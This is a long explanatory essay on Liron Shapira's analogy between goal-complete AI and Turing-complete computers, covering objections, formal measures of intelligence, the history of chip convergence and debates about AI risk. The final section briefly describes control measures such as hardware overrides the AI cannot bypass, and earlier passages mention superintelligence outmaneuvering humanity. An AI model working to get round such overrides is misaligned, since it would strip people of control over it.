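# Goal-completeness: Liron Shapira's analogy between general AI and the universal computer

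## What does "goal-complete" mean, and what does it borrow from Turing-completeness?

Goal-completeness is a proposed property of artificial intelligence. An AI is goal-complete if a user can give it any goal and it chooses actions that effectively bring that goal about. Liron Shapira introduced the term on December 20, 2023, in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI*. Shapira is a tech entrepreneur who started the podcast Doom Debates about half a year later. "AGI" in the title stands for artificial general intelligence, a system competent across roughly the full range of tasks people can do.

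Shapira predicts that AI development will end in goal-complete systems, much as the electronics industry ended up putting programmable chips in nearly everything. He modeled the name on "Turing-complete", a term from the theory of computation.

### One machine that can run all the others

The mathematician Alan Turing needed an exact account of what it means to calculate something by following rules. In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936), he began with a person computing a number on paper and reduced the activity to a very simple machine, now called a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each blank or bearing one symbol. The machine works on one square at a time and is always in one of a limited number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a fixed table of rules gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and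 the state to enter next.

Two rules are enough for a working example, a slightly simplified version of the first machine in Turing's paper:

- In state 1, on a blank square: write 0, move right, go to state 2.
- In state 2, on a blank square: write 1, move right, go to state 1.

This machine prints 010101 and so on forever when it is started in state 1 on an empty tape. It can't do anything else, so anyone who wanted a different sequence would apparently have to build a different machine.

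Turing found a way around this by writing the rules on a tape. In his notation, D followed by one or more As stands for a state, D followed by one or more Cs stands for a symbol, and D alone stands for a blank. The rule for state 1 becomes DADDCRDAA, which breaks up into DA (state 1), D (blank), DC (write 0), R (move right) and DAA (go to state 2). A universal Turing machine takes such a description as input and does what the described machine would do.

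Hadzilacos (2024), in *Church’s thesis and the universal Turing machine*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Toronto, builds a universal machine with three tapes. One tape holds the description of another machine, the second holds a copy of that machine's tape, and the third holds its current state. If the description is of the 0101 machine, the state tape starts at "state 1" and the copied tape is blank, so the universal machine searches the description for the rule that begins with state 1 and a blank. It finds the rule, writes a 0 on the copied tape, moves one place to the right there, and changes the state tape to "state 2". On the next round, it finds the other rule in the same way and writes a 1 after the 0. The universal machine has no rule of its own about alternating digits, and it would add if it were given the description of an adding machine.

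Andrew Hodges explains in The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *Computable Numbers and the Turing Machine, 1936* that past a certain limited degree of complexity, harder tasks need only more storage. This was not obvious, since one might expect them to need more complicated machines. Hodges also describes the universal machine in modern terms as a computer, with the other Turing machines as the programs it runs.

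A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. Virtually every programming language is Turing-complete, and so are ordinary computers if we ignore their finite memory. The term describes what a system can compute in principle, however slowly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, some computable functions may need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

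### Goals in place of programs

Shapira defines a goal-complete AI as one that takes an arbitrary goal as its input and "outputs actions to effectively steer the future toward that goal". A goal here specifies which future states of the world count as success, or how good each one is. Shapira's examples make the intended sense of "arbitrary goal" fairly clear, although commenters on LessWrong disputed whether the phrase can have a precise meaning. In replies under the post, Shapira counts humans as goal-complete because they can take up almost any aim and often make some headway with it, but excludes other animals and narrow AI, meaning systems built for one kind of task. Shapira adds that the term refers to what most people mean by AGI.

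The analogy pairs the terms as follows.

| Computation | Shapira's counterpart in AI |
|---|---|
| Program (the description of a particular machine) | Goal |
| Carrying out the computation | Steering the future toward the goal |
| Special-purpose circuit | Narrow AI |
| Universal Turing machine | Goal-complete AI |

Shapira's example is a modern microwave oven, which contains a general-purpose chip and a program that makes the chip behave as, say, a countdown timer. A goal-complete AI would likewise layer a particular goal on top of a general ability to steer. Shapira credits part of this idea to an earlier post, "Steering Systems", which separates a "goal engine" from the code that directs it.

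A chess program takes a position on the board and outputs a move. Its builders set its goal, checkmate, when they wrote it, and the user can't change it. A system that accepts instructions in ordinary language can be given many different goals. Its owner might tell it to win a game of chess, book a week in Lisbon for under a thousand euros, or cut a factory's costs by a tenth without laying anyone off. The chess game requires the rules and some way of looking ahead, the trip requires timetables, prices and a means of payment, and the factory requires an understanding of machines, suppliers and wages. If the system makes good progress on all of these, and on whatever else its owner thinks of, it is what Shapira means by "goal-complete".

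The example also shows that the two columns of the table do not quite match. When the universal machine runs the 0101 machine, it never has to work out what to do, because it can look up each step on the description tape. "Cut the factory's costs by a tenth" specifies only a result. The goal-complete AI has to work out the steps itself, and that ability is most of what people mean when they call a system intelligent.

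### A theorem on one side and a definition on the other

The existence of a universal Turing machine is a theorem, proved by constructing the machine step by step, roughly as above. As Hadzilacos states it, the universal machine takes a description of any machine M and an input, then accepts the input if M accepts it, rejects it if M rejects it, and runs forever if M runs forever.

Goal-completeness is a definition, not a theorem. Shapira offers no construction that turns an arbitrary goal into effective actions, and Turing's method does not carry over because it depends on having a recipe to copy. Shapira argues that people are already goal-complete, in the sense that many of them can produce plans that do much better than chance on a very broad range of goals. This observation about one species gives some reason to think that such systems are possible, but it does not show how to build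 one or establish how broad the range is.

Shapira's proposal may be closer to Church's thesis, the claim that Turing machines can carry out every algorithm. Hadzilacos notes that this isn't a theorem either, since it ties an informal idea to a mathematical one. Computer scientists accept it largely because several very different definitions of computation, developed independently, turned out to cover the same class of functions. Goal-completeness has no such agreement between independent definitions to support it so far. In the comments, Shapira describes the definition more modestly, as progress toward formalizing the idea that people have more general intelligence than other animals.

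One commenter objected that the comparison fails because optimization, unlike computation, has no single correct output. Shapira answered that analogies always differ in their details and that a goal can come with degrees of success. This is a fair reply, but it means someone has to say how much success a system needs to count as goal-complete. Turing-completeness doesn't require that decision, because a machine either reproduces another's computation or doesn't.

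### How well must it do?

The post compares a goal-complete AI's ability to "optimize toward any other AI's goal" with a universal machine's ability to run any other machine's computation. On a weak reading, this means the general system can make real progress toward any narrow AI's goal. On a strong reading, it means the general system can do so at least as well as the narrow AI.

The gap between the two readings can be large. Compared with a chess program, a decent club player satisfies the weak reading, since the player can adopt the goal of winning and will beat opponents who move at random. But the player will lose nearly every game against the program. Shapira calls humans as a species goal-complete, yet narrow AI outperforms them at many of the tasks it was built for. He can therefore only mean the weak reading, at least for people working unaided.

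In an exchange with a computer engineer in the comments, Shapira predicts that goal-complete AI will outperform both narrower AIs and humans, and that it will be at least as reliable as narrow systems such as Go-playing AIs and self-driving cars. This strong reading is a forecast that does not follow from the definition.

The strong reading is easier to satisfy than it looks, though, because the general system can use other programs. If told to win at chess, it can run an existing chess program and copy the moves, as a person with a laptop already can. If no such program exists, it may be able to write one. Shapira makes a similar point about hardware in the same exchange. He concedes that narrow designs will sometimes be cheaper, as with the special chips used to mine Bitcoin, but adds that a goal-complete AI would often solve problems by "creating optimized problem-specific hardware".

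To delegate chess to a program, the system needs access to a computer, enough time, and the judgment to see that a chess program is the right tool. A universal Turing machine is also slow, since it takes many steps to imitate one step of the machine it is running, but it still counts as universal because the theorem ignores speed. In steering, speed is often part of the goal. For example, an AI that needs an hour to write a chess program will lose a five-minute game on time.

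Delegation also helps only where a narrow solution exists or is easy to produce. Nobody sells a program that cuts any given factory's costs by a tenth without layoffs. Both readings compare the general system with narrow AIs, but there may be no narrow AI for a goal like this one. Shapira's definition includes such goals because it refers to an "arbitrary goal", which makes it more demanding than the comparison with the universal machine would suggest.

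### Why a Turing-complete system need not be goal-complete

Despite the similar names, a Turing-complete system need not be goal-complete, or even close to it. A new laptop is Turing-complete in the usual sense, but it cannot book a trip. If a goal-complete AI can exist as a program, the laptop could run it, given enough time and memory. But the laptop could also run a program that loses every game of chess it plays, and Turing-completeness doesn't help anyone find the goal-complete program.

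Goal-completeness comes closer to implying Turing-completeness than the reverse. "Print the output of this program" is a valid goal, so a goal-complete AI would have to be able to get computations done, if only by using a computer.

A recent result about language models illustrates the difference. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (September 2026) proved that a single transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, cannot reproduce a Turing machine's answers on inputs of every length if it works with finite numerical precision, even if it may write out its reasoning first. Such a transformer fails even at ordinary arithmetic once the expressions are long enough, partly because rounding causes its record of each symbol's position to start repeating.

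Unlimited precision does not fully remove the problem. Qiao and colleagues showed that, in a network with L layers reading n symbols, changing any one symbol except the last shifts the output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, which shrinks toward zero as the input gets longer. But changing one digit of a long arithmetic expression can change the answer, so beyond some length the network cannot keep the right answer ahead of the wrong ones by any fixed margin.

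Transformers that are not Turing-complete on their own can be part of an agent that is. An agent is a system that calls the model repeatedly and keeps notes between calls. The agent that Qiao and colleagues define has one transformer to decide what to do next, another to carry out the step, a memory, and a few simple tools for moving text in and out of that memory. They proved that for any Turing machine, one can build an agent of this type that gives the same answers. Each cycle of the agent reproduces one step of the Turing machine, in a loop much like the one in Hadzilacos's proof.

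These results concern what the systems can compute, and the proof relies on transformers whose internal settings are chosen to suit the task. It doesn't guarantee that trained models will have such settings. Qiao and colleagues also tested agents of this design, built on existing language models, on 1,300 arithmetic problems with up to 30 operations each. With the model GLM-4.5-Air, the agent got 83.38% of them right, compared with 72.92% for the model answering in one go. The agent's advantage grew with the number of operations, reaching 35 percentage points at 30. On short problems, the agent sometimes did no better or even worse, because an error at any step makes the final answer wrong.

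GLM-4.5-Air is well behind the best models of late 2026, so its scores don't indicate what current AI can do. They show how far a Turing-complete design can fall short in practice on problems that have one correct answer and a known method. Of the agent's 216 failures, 60 came from doing the operations in the wrong order. Arithmetic has fixed rules for the order of operations, but a system meant to cut a factory's costs would have to decide what to do next without such rules.

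## Can "any goal" be given a precise meaning?

Shapira's definition requires a goal-complete AI to accept an arbitrary goal. Commenting on the post, LessWrong user Razied objected that no system could do much with an arbitrary goal. Razied treated a goal as a set of acceptable states of the universe and pointed out that most such sets have no pattern. Averaged over all of them, Razied argued, a "stupid random action generator" does as well as a superintelligence. If so, progress in AI only means tuning systems to the few goals people care about, and "goal-complete" can't be rigorous in the way "Turing-complete" is.

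### The No Free Lunch theorem

Razied based the objection on a result in Wolpert and Macready's *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997). Suppose a searcher is looking for a good point in a finite set. Each point has one of a finite number of values, and the searcher learns a point's value only by trying it. It can use everything it has found so far to choose the next point. Wolpert and Macready proved that if every possible assignment of values to points is equally likely, all searchers, including those that choose at random, do equally well on average after trying the same number of different points. Even for finding the highest point, a searcher that moves uphill does no better on average than one that moves downhill.

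Steven Byrnes uses dice to explain why in *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*. If someone sets each value by secretly rolling a die, the values already seen carry no information about the others, so even a clever searcher can't learn anything useful from them.

Wolpert and Macready accepted that no practitioner faces a uniform spread of problems, but warned that a problem's structure helps only if the search method matches it.

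### A test with eight goals

A small example shows whether the theorem supports Razied's conclusion. Suppose the only possible futures are A, B and C. A goal is a set of acceptable futures, so there are eight goals, including the empty set and the set of all three futures. One system ignores its goal and always brings about A. Another system reads its goal and can bring about any of the three futures.

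| Acceptable futures | Ignores the goal | Reads the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails |
| A | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B | Fails | Succeeds |
| C | Fails | Succeeds |
| A or B | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| A or C | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| B or C | Fails | Succeeds |
| A, B or C | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The system that ignores its goal succeeds on four of the eight goals, and picking a future at random also succeeds on four on average. The system that reads its goal succeeds on seven and fails only on the one that is impossible to achieve. Although all goals count equally here, as in Razied's argument, the two systems do not perform equally well.

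The theorem does apply to a system that isn't told its goal and has to try each future to find out whether it is acceptable. The first try succeeds on four of the eight goals, the second on two more and the third on one more, whatever order it tries them in. Razied's conclusion therefore depends on the goal being hidden, whereas in Shapira's definition the system is given the goal as input.

But knowing the goal doesn't always reveal how to reach it. Wolpert and Macready note that even a fully specified function can be "effectively unknown", because we may not know where its best point is. In the example, the second system also knows which action leads to which future. If that link were random and hidden, the system would have to resort to trial and error.

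Another commenter answered that the theorem is irrelevant in worlds like ours, which are only a subset of the possible ones. Razied replied that the average was over goals, not worlds, and that physics does not restrict what someone might want. The commenter linked to the explainer by Byrnes, who argues that the theorem has almost nothing to do with AGI because making plans in the real world is very different from guessing dice rolls. Razied was right that the average was over goals, so the regularity of the world is not enough by itself to answer the objection. It does explain how a system that knows its goal could also learn which actions achieve it.

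### What survives of the objection

Most goals in Razied's sense have no short description. With 1,000 possible futures there are 2^1000 goals, but fewer than 2^900 descriptions shorter than 900 bits, so at most one goal in 2^100, or about 10^30, can have a description that short. The real world has vastly more than 1,000 possible states, so nobody could type in a typical goal, and "arbitrary goal" can only mean a goal that someone can state.

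Goals picked at random from this set are also unlike the ones people have. With 1,000 futures, more than 99% of goals are satisfied by between 450 and 550 of them, so a system that does nothing in particular succeeds about half the time. People usually want something that is easy to describe and hard to get by luck.

Restricting "any goal" to goals that have a description isn't much of a problem for Shapira's analogy, because a universal Turing machine has a similar limit. It can run every machine that has a finite table of rules, but most functions on the whole numbers have no such table. A description guarantees less for a goal than for a machine, though, because many goals that are easy to state are impossible to achieve.

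Razied's other example was a goal that fixes the location of every atom in the universe. A person trying to achieve it would do no better than a monkey or a random process, because nobody can control every atom. The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't explain this failure, since the person knows exactly what the goal is. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a physical argument for why the person fails in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Putting one part of the world in order creates disorder elsewhere, for example as waste heat. People get what they want only because they don't care where the heat goes, and a goal that covers every atom leaves nowhere to put the disorder.

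Shapira called Razied's standard pedantic and said it would rule out Turing-completeness too. Most Turing machines, Shapira wrote, print something like 10^100 nearly random digits, which no computer on Earth can reproduce. That is true of physical computers, but Turing's theorem is about an ideal machine with unlimited tape, which could print all the digits. Goal-completeness has no comparable ideal version, because the limits on moving atoms are part of the world the system has to steer.

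### The weight on "effectively"

Razied then proposed an AI that takes random actions until it happens to reach an acceptable state. It would eventually reach any goal, provided none of its actions made the goal impossible. Razied concluded that the interesting part of the definition was the word "effectively", rather than the arbitrariness of the goal.

Shapira agreed that a system that steers very slowly or weakly is a degenerate case, then asked whether a Turing machine that lists every possible output would count as universal. Another commenter, who had objected that steering has no single correct output, replied that the comparison fails because the machine needs to halt.

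The commenter was right. A machine that lists everything will eventually print the correct answer, but it never stops there or marks it as correct, so the definition of universality excludes it without any judgment about speed. Razied's random actor does reach the goal and can stop when it gets there, so only the word "effectively" excludes it.

As a fallback, Shapira argued that the term is useful even without a sharp boundary, because real systems fall into two clusters. One contains humans, natural selection and "probably AI starting in a few years", and the other contains other animals and narrow AI. This claim is about systems that exist, so it doesn't require any of them to succeed at every conceivable goal. But natural selection is an odd member of the first cluster, since nobody can give it a goal as input. Shapira also said GPT-4 was goal-complete over an unusually large domain,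 which suggests that a system can lie between the clusters.

### Measuring how small a target the system hits

Shapira traced the disagreement to whether Yudkowsky's idea of optimization power is coherent enough. The measure needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a way of counting them. Yudkowsky counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved and compares that number with the total:

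optimization power in bits = log2(all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), reaching the second-best of eight outcomes takes 2 bits of optimisation, because two of the eight are at least that good. Hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits.

The measure distinguishes goals that the table above treats alike. Bringing about A when only A is acceptable takes log2(3) bits, or about 1.6. If B is also acceptable, it takes about 0.6 bits. If everything is acceptable, it takes none, so a system gets no credit for a goal it cannot fail to meet.

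Measuring optimization in bits would not by itself exclude Razied's random actor, which has a better-than-even chance of hitting a one-in-a-million target if it gets a million tries. In an earlier post, *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, so that intelligence means efficient optimization. This gives "effectively" some meaning, although someone still has to decide how to add up time, energy and materials.

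Yudkowsky's measure works for any ranking of outcomes, but it scores one result under one ranking and does not combine scores across goals to rate the whole system. The number of bits also depends on how one counts the outcomes, and Yudkowsky accepts that exact measurement is impossible outside small, formal domains. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) objects that bits measure how hard a result is to find, not how good it is. A plan could be thousands of bits harder to find than a human's plan but only slightly better. In a comment on *Measuring Optimization Power*, the economist Robin Hanson wrote that it was not yet clear what distinguishes this kind of optimization from wealth and power.

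### Scoring a system over every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, do combine results into a single score. They define intelligence informally as the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment here is a complete set of rules for what the agent observes and how much reward it receives after each action. The goal is always to collect reward, so each set of rules also determines what the agent has to do. The formula is:

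Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ in which the total reward can't exceed 1. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each extra bit halves the weight.

Legg and Hutter point out that the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't apply, because the weights are unequal. They also show that the score favors breadth. The chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, since chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that remembers which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

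The formula covers a huge range of tasks but gives most of them very little weight. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments need descriptions longer than 100 bits, yet those with shorter descriptions almost completely determine the score.

The choice of programming language causes a deeper problem. A program's length depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching machines changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits, but a change of 20 bits multiplies or divides a weight by about a million.

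Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that with a suitable reference machine, any computable way of behaving can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. For example, the machine can give great weight to an environment in which the agent never receives reward again after departing from a chosen routine, such as repeating the same action. AIXI, the theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score on one machine, can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on another. Leike and Hutter concluded that the score is "entirely subjective" without a natural choice of machine, and nobody has found one.

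Universal intelligence also departs from Shapira's idea of giving a system its goal. Legg and Hutter considered telling the agent its goal in words, but decided that this would assume too much about its command of language. Instead, their agent has to work out the task from its rewards.

### Bounding how often the system fails

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to Shapira's definition because its agent receives the goal as an input. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's results stay the same over time.

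The simplest goals are to be in one of a chosen set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals are sequences of these simple goals, and the number in the sequence is the goal's depth. A goal can also include alternatives, as in one example where a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault.

An agent meets the standard if, for every goal up to depth n,

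P(the agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent succeeds)

Here δ is the maximum failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to succeed at least 60% of the time. This deals with Razied's goal about every atom, because failing at a goal that no agent can achieve doesn't count against the agent.

Richens and colleagues proved that an agent meeting this standard must have learned how its environment works. They offer the agent choices between two incompatible goals and use its decisions to estimate how likely each action is to lead to each state. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

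√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an outcome with an even chance and an agent with a failure rate of 0.2, this gives an error of at most 0.11 at depth 51 and 0.06 at depth 201. An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need to know these probabilities, and Richens and colleagues proved that its choices may give no information about them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that observe only part of their environment and to less general agents.

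The proof requires competence only on a small set of n goals. Doing well on those takes enough knowledge of the environment to plan, in principle, for any other well-defined goal. This result is the closest thing to a theorem supporting goal-completeness. However, Richens and colleagues note that they prove only that the knowledge is present in the agent's behavior, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent could still do well on the n goals and badly on others.

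Their experiment shows how demanding "every goal" is. They trained agents in a random environment with just 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent failed completely on some goals at every depth tested, however much training data they used, but its average failure rate was low enough for them to recover a good model of the environment. If an agent can't meet the strict standard in a world of 20 states, a usable definition of goal-completeness will probably have to use an average over goals, which again raises the question of how to weight them.

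The standard also leaves out some ordinary goals. The agent's goals can require it to reach a state but not to avoid one forever, so "Never lay anyone off" fits only if it is limited to a fixed number of steps.

### Threshold or matter of degree?

Unlike Turing-completeness, all three measures are matters of degree, with no point at which a system becomes general. Shapira still believes that generality has a threshold, and defended this view in 2026 in *Debate with @lumpenspace (AI Accelerationist)*. Shapira argued that people can ask what the world will be like in 100 years but a rat can't, and that the same is true of most interesting questions.

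The physicist David Deutsch also believes in a threshold. According to Shapira, Deutsch calls people "universal explainers", a higher standard than being universal computers, and thinks there are no interesting thresholds beyond it. Shapira accepts that people are universal but expects that much more effective minds are possible and could crush humans "like ants".

Lumpenspace, an advocate of faster AI development, answered that punched tape had crossed the universality threshold too, so crossing it proved little. Lumpenspace also argued that if reasoning begins at a threshold that people have already passed, a superintelligence can't be so far above them. The first point is a good objection to Shapira's appeal to the theory of computation, because a threshold that simple machines can cross doesn't explain the difference between rats and people. The second is weaker, because two universal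 computers can differ enormously in speed.

Shapira calls humans goal-complete because they can represent almost any goal and make progress toward it. This suggests a better way to divide the question, by treating those two abilities separately. Representing goals could plausibly have a threshold, since a language that lets its users combine words without limit can express endlessly many goals, while a chess program has only one. Achieving goals is a matter of degree, just as chess players all know what checkmate is but differ in how well they can achieve it.

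## Why does Shapira expect AI to become goal-complete?

Shapira's definition leaves open whether anyone will ever build a goal-complete AI. The case that someone will rests on the history of electronics, in which programmable chips replaced circuits designed for a single product. Shapira calls this convergence, meaning that designs made for different purposes end up with the same general architecture. The argument in *Goal-Completeness is like Turing-Completeness for AGI* has roughly five steps:

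1. Running a video game, editing a document and timing a microwave oven look like different tasks, but all of them consist of following instructions for processing information.
2. One general design, a Turing-complete chip with a program, can therefore do them all, and it has replaced special circuits in nearly every product.
3. Today's tools also have something in common, because they are all clumsy ways of steering the future toward outcomes people want.
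4. A general design for steering is possible, since natural selection found one in the human brain, and GPT-4 was the biggest step toward it so far.
5. AI will therefore converge on goal-complete systems, as electronics converged on programmable chips.

Shapira aims the argument at people who dismiss the risks of AI because of what language models can't yet do. Shapira compares this to looking at the circuit board of Breakout, Atari's 1976 brick-breaking game, and objecting that nobody could play Doom on it. The objection would have been true, but a poor guide to the hardware games would soon run on.

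### From computers to circuits and back

Shapira's story starts with someone explaining in 1970 that all video games have their own logic circuits. But there was no video game industry then, according to The Strong National Museum of Play. The best-known game, Spacewar!, ran on general-purpose computers in research labs. Nolan Bushnell, who later co-founded Atari, wanted to turn it into an arcade game, but the computers that could run it cost more than $100,000. A $4,000 minicomputer came out in 1970, and Bushnell's team struggled for months to make the game run smoothly on it. They then realized that custom circuits could run a simpler version for less money, and used them to build Computer Space (1971).

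The simpler version left out the gravity that had let Spacewar! players swing their ships around a star. As The MIT Press Reader's *Before Pong, There Was Computer Space* explains, the television technology inside Computer Space couldn't calculate gravity's effects. A rival, Galaxy Game, had gravity because it ran on a general-purpose computer, but the computer made it too expensive to produce as an arcade game.

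So arcade games had their own circuits because circuits were cheap, not because their makers had overlooked the general solution. Microprocessors then became cheap too. In 1975 the Japanese company Taito released Western Gun, which used simple circuits. According to The Franklin Institute's *From Transistors to Microprocessors*, Midway rebuilt the machine around the Intel 8080 microprocessor when it released the game in the United States that November as Gun Fight. Guinness World Records' *First arcade game to use a microprocessor* gives the chip's lower price as part of the explanation.

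Shapira is right that Breakout had its own circuits, and the version Atari manufactured used about 100 chips. But by 1976 arcades already had Gun Fight, which ran on a microprocessor, so an observer could have predicted the move from dedicated circuits to software without knowing any theory of computation. Two years later, Atari was selling Breakout as a program for its home console.

Household appliances made the same change. Texas Instruments sold single-chip microcontrollers for under $2, and many toys and appliances used its TMS 1000, according to the Computer History Museum's *Microprocessors Flourish*. The museum traces that chip to a 1971 calculator design and gives microwave ovens as an example of what such chips control. Shapira's microwave example is therefore accurate, and the change was under way by the mid-1970s.

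### Why programmable chips won

Turing proved that a general design was possible about 40 years before arcade games switched to chips, but his proof did not affect the price.

Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, give an economic explanation. The ENIAC of 1946 was in theory a universal computer, but it mostly calculated artillery tables, and its operators had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation. Storing the instructions in memory removed the need for rewiring. After that, sales of general-purpose chips paid for better chips, which attracted more buyers, whose purchases funded further improvements.

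While this cycle lasted, a specialized chip was usually a bad investment. The performance per dollar of general-purpose chips improved by as much as 48% a year, and at that rate a specialized chip that started out twice as good would lose its lead in less than two years. At 8% a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the same lead lasts about nine years. Thompson and Spanuth also estimated how many specialized chips a buyer would need to recover the design costs.

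| Advantage of the specialized chip | Chips needed at 48% yearly improvement | Chips needed at 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times faster | about 83,000 | about 15,000 |
| 2 times faster | about 1,000,000 | about 81,000 |

Specialization has returned as progress has slowed. Bitcoin miners use chips built for that one calculation. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, has moved to graphics processors, which do about 100 times as many calculations in parallel as an ordinary processor. Thompson and Spanuth (2019) also point to Tensor Processing Units, which Google designed for its own kind of deep learning. In 2018, for the first time, specialized processors supplied most of the computing power of the new machines on the list of the world's 500 biggest supercomputers.

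This weakens the claim that electronics converged permanently, but it doesn't reverse it. Specialized processors often need a general-purpose one to control them, and a graphics processor can run many different programs. Bitcoin chips are a clearer exception, as Shapira concedes. General-purpose chips also still run microwaves and toothbrushes, which wouldn't benefit from a faster chip.

For AI, the more useful lesson may be that the value of building narrow systems depends on how fast general ones improve. If general models keep improving quickly, a company that spends a year building a narrow system may find that the next general model beats it. If progress slows, narrow systems will be worth building again. Thompson and Spanuth were writing about chips and did not draw this conclusion, but their reasoning doesn't depend on anything specific to chips. It suggests that Shapira's convergence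 could happen and later partly reverse.

### Is steering a single kind of task?

The analogy also works only if "steering the future" is one kind of task, as "processing information" is. We can say precisely what all information-processing tasks have in common. For example, a game designer has to specify what the game keeps track of and how each action changes it, and Shapira points out that any such specification already describes a computation.

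Venkatesh Rao, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism*, thinks this doesn't carry over to AI, because a universal Turing machine is general relative to a clean notion of computability and intelligence has no such notion. Rao compares expecting AI to become general in this sense to expecting better and better airplanes to turn into a time machine.

Rao's comparison to a time machine is too strong, since nobody has seen one, whereas people do pursue a great variety of goals. But Rao is right that describing both booking a trip and curing a disease as steering the future doesn't show that a single method is good at both.

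Part of Shapira's evidence that one method can cover many tasks comes from AI itself. In the post, he describes GPT-4 as the furthest anyone had gone in combining the power to achieve outcomes with a very broad way of specifying them, through prompts in ordinary language. In *AI Alignment Is Solved?!*, an October 2023 debate with the AI researcher Quintin Pope, he traces the same trend from board games. AlphaZero learned chess without studying human games, and MuZero then learned without being told the rules. Language models went further, because people could ask them about chess or almost anything else.

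Pope didn't dispute the trend, but replied that any progress in AI would look like this. A classic chess program searches through possible moves and picks the one with the highest score. Pope agreed that a system that planned this way in the real world would be dangerous, but he thought the field was moving away from such designs toward systems that imitate courses of action that have worked before. He thought even MuZero learns by imitating its own past successes.

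Goal-completeness concerns what a system can do when given a goal, so an imitator that reliably achieved its users' goals would qualify, however it worked internally. Pope's argument therefore counts less against Shapira's definition than against his conclusion that the end point is dangerous. Pope's doubts about how far any learning system can get beyond its data challenge the words "any goal" more directly.

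### Do people have a general intelligence algorithm?

Shapira's other evidence is the human brain. Beavers evolved over many generations to build dams, but people have flown in space without evolving to do so. Shapira concludes that human brains contain something close to a general method for getting from goals to actions, and that AI developers are likely to find one too.

Pope, then a PhD student at Oregon State University, did not think such a method explained much. He argued that a learning system's abilities stay close to the data it learned from, and that the same is true of people. A beaver's experience is mostly lost when it dies. A species that can pass on what each generation learns should advance far faster, so Pope could explain the Moon landing without a special algorithm. Robin Hanson also credits culture for human success.

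Pope and Shapira used Einstein as a test case for their disagreement. Pope said that discovering special relativity required a lot of earlier knowledge about what physical laws tend to look like. Shapira answered that this knowledge would fit in a pamphlet, and that the rest was reasoning. Pope doubted that a pamphlet would be nearly enough.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Accumulated knowledge explains why people reached the Moon in 1969 and not 50,000 years earlier, when their brains were much the same. But some difference in brains presumably explains why people can build up so much knowledge and beavers can't. That difference could be a general method of reasoning or something more modest, such as language or a talent for copying others.

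Near the end of the debate, Pope granted that some possible program would fit Shapira's description of a superintelligence, one that could outmaneuver humanity in pursuit of any goal, but he did not think current techniques could produce it. Shapira argued that developers who got anywhere near such a program would keep moving toward it, because each step would make the system more useful. Pope denied this, and doubted that the program would be much more capable than the alternatives. Neither persuaded the other, although Shapira said Pope had made survival slightly easier to imagine, and Pope admitted that it was still mysterious how far logical reasoning can take a system beyond its training data.

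Using the brain as evidence of convergence has another problem. Shapira says natural selection "recently stumbled onto" a goal-complete design, and takes this as a sign that the property is highly convergent. Biologists usually speak of convergence when separate lineages arrive at the same solution, as birds and bats did with wings. *Limits to Learning* points out that crows, parrots, elephants, dolphins, octopuses and their relatives, and nonhuman primates have all reached similar levels of intelligence and only humans have gone past them, which suggests that convergence extends only to moderate intelligence.

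Shapira could reply that the first species to evolve a goal-complete brain takes over the planet before a second can. That may be true, but it only explains why we would see a single case even if goal-completeness were convergent. A single case shows that such a brain is possible, but it is poor evidence that designers with different aims will keep arriving at goal-completeness.

### The engineer's objection

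An engineer who had worked on both microcontrollers and AI chips commented that the post makes a hidden assumption. Programmable chips became standard because logic gates are cheap and reliable. A microwave's chip does many calculations that a simple timer wouldn't need, but this does no harm because almost none of them go wrong. When parts were less reliable, engineers used as few of them as possible.

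If a process has 1,000 steps and each works 99.9% of the time, the whole process works only about 37% of the time, unless something catches the errors. Chips carry out billions of steps per second, so they are usable only because their error rate is far below 0.1%. An AI reasoning toward a goal also takes many steps, and its error rate is much higher than a chip's.

The engineer expected companies to respond by restricting their AI. They could train a small model to copy a large one on a single task, limit its input, and stop it from learning further. They could bolt a robot arm to the floor so that it could only damage what it could reach. They could also add safeguards that the AI could not override. The engineer had seen a water heater with a thermal fuse that cut the power if the microcontroller failed to turn off the heating element, and had worked on a self-driving car in which a simple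 microcontroller could take control away from the AI.

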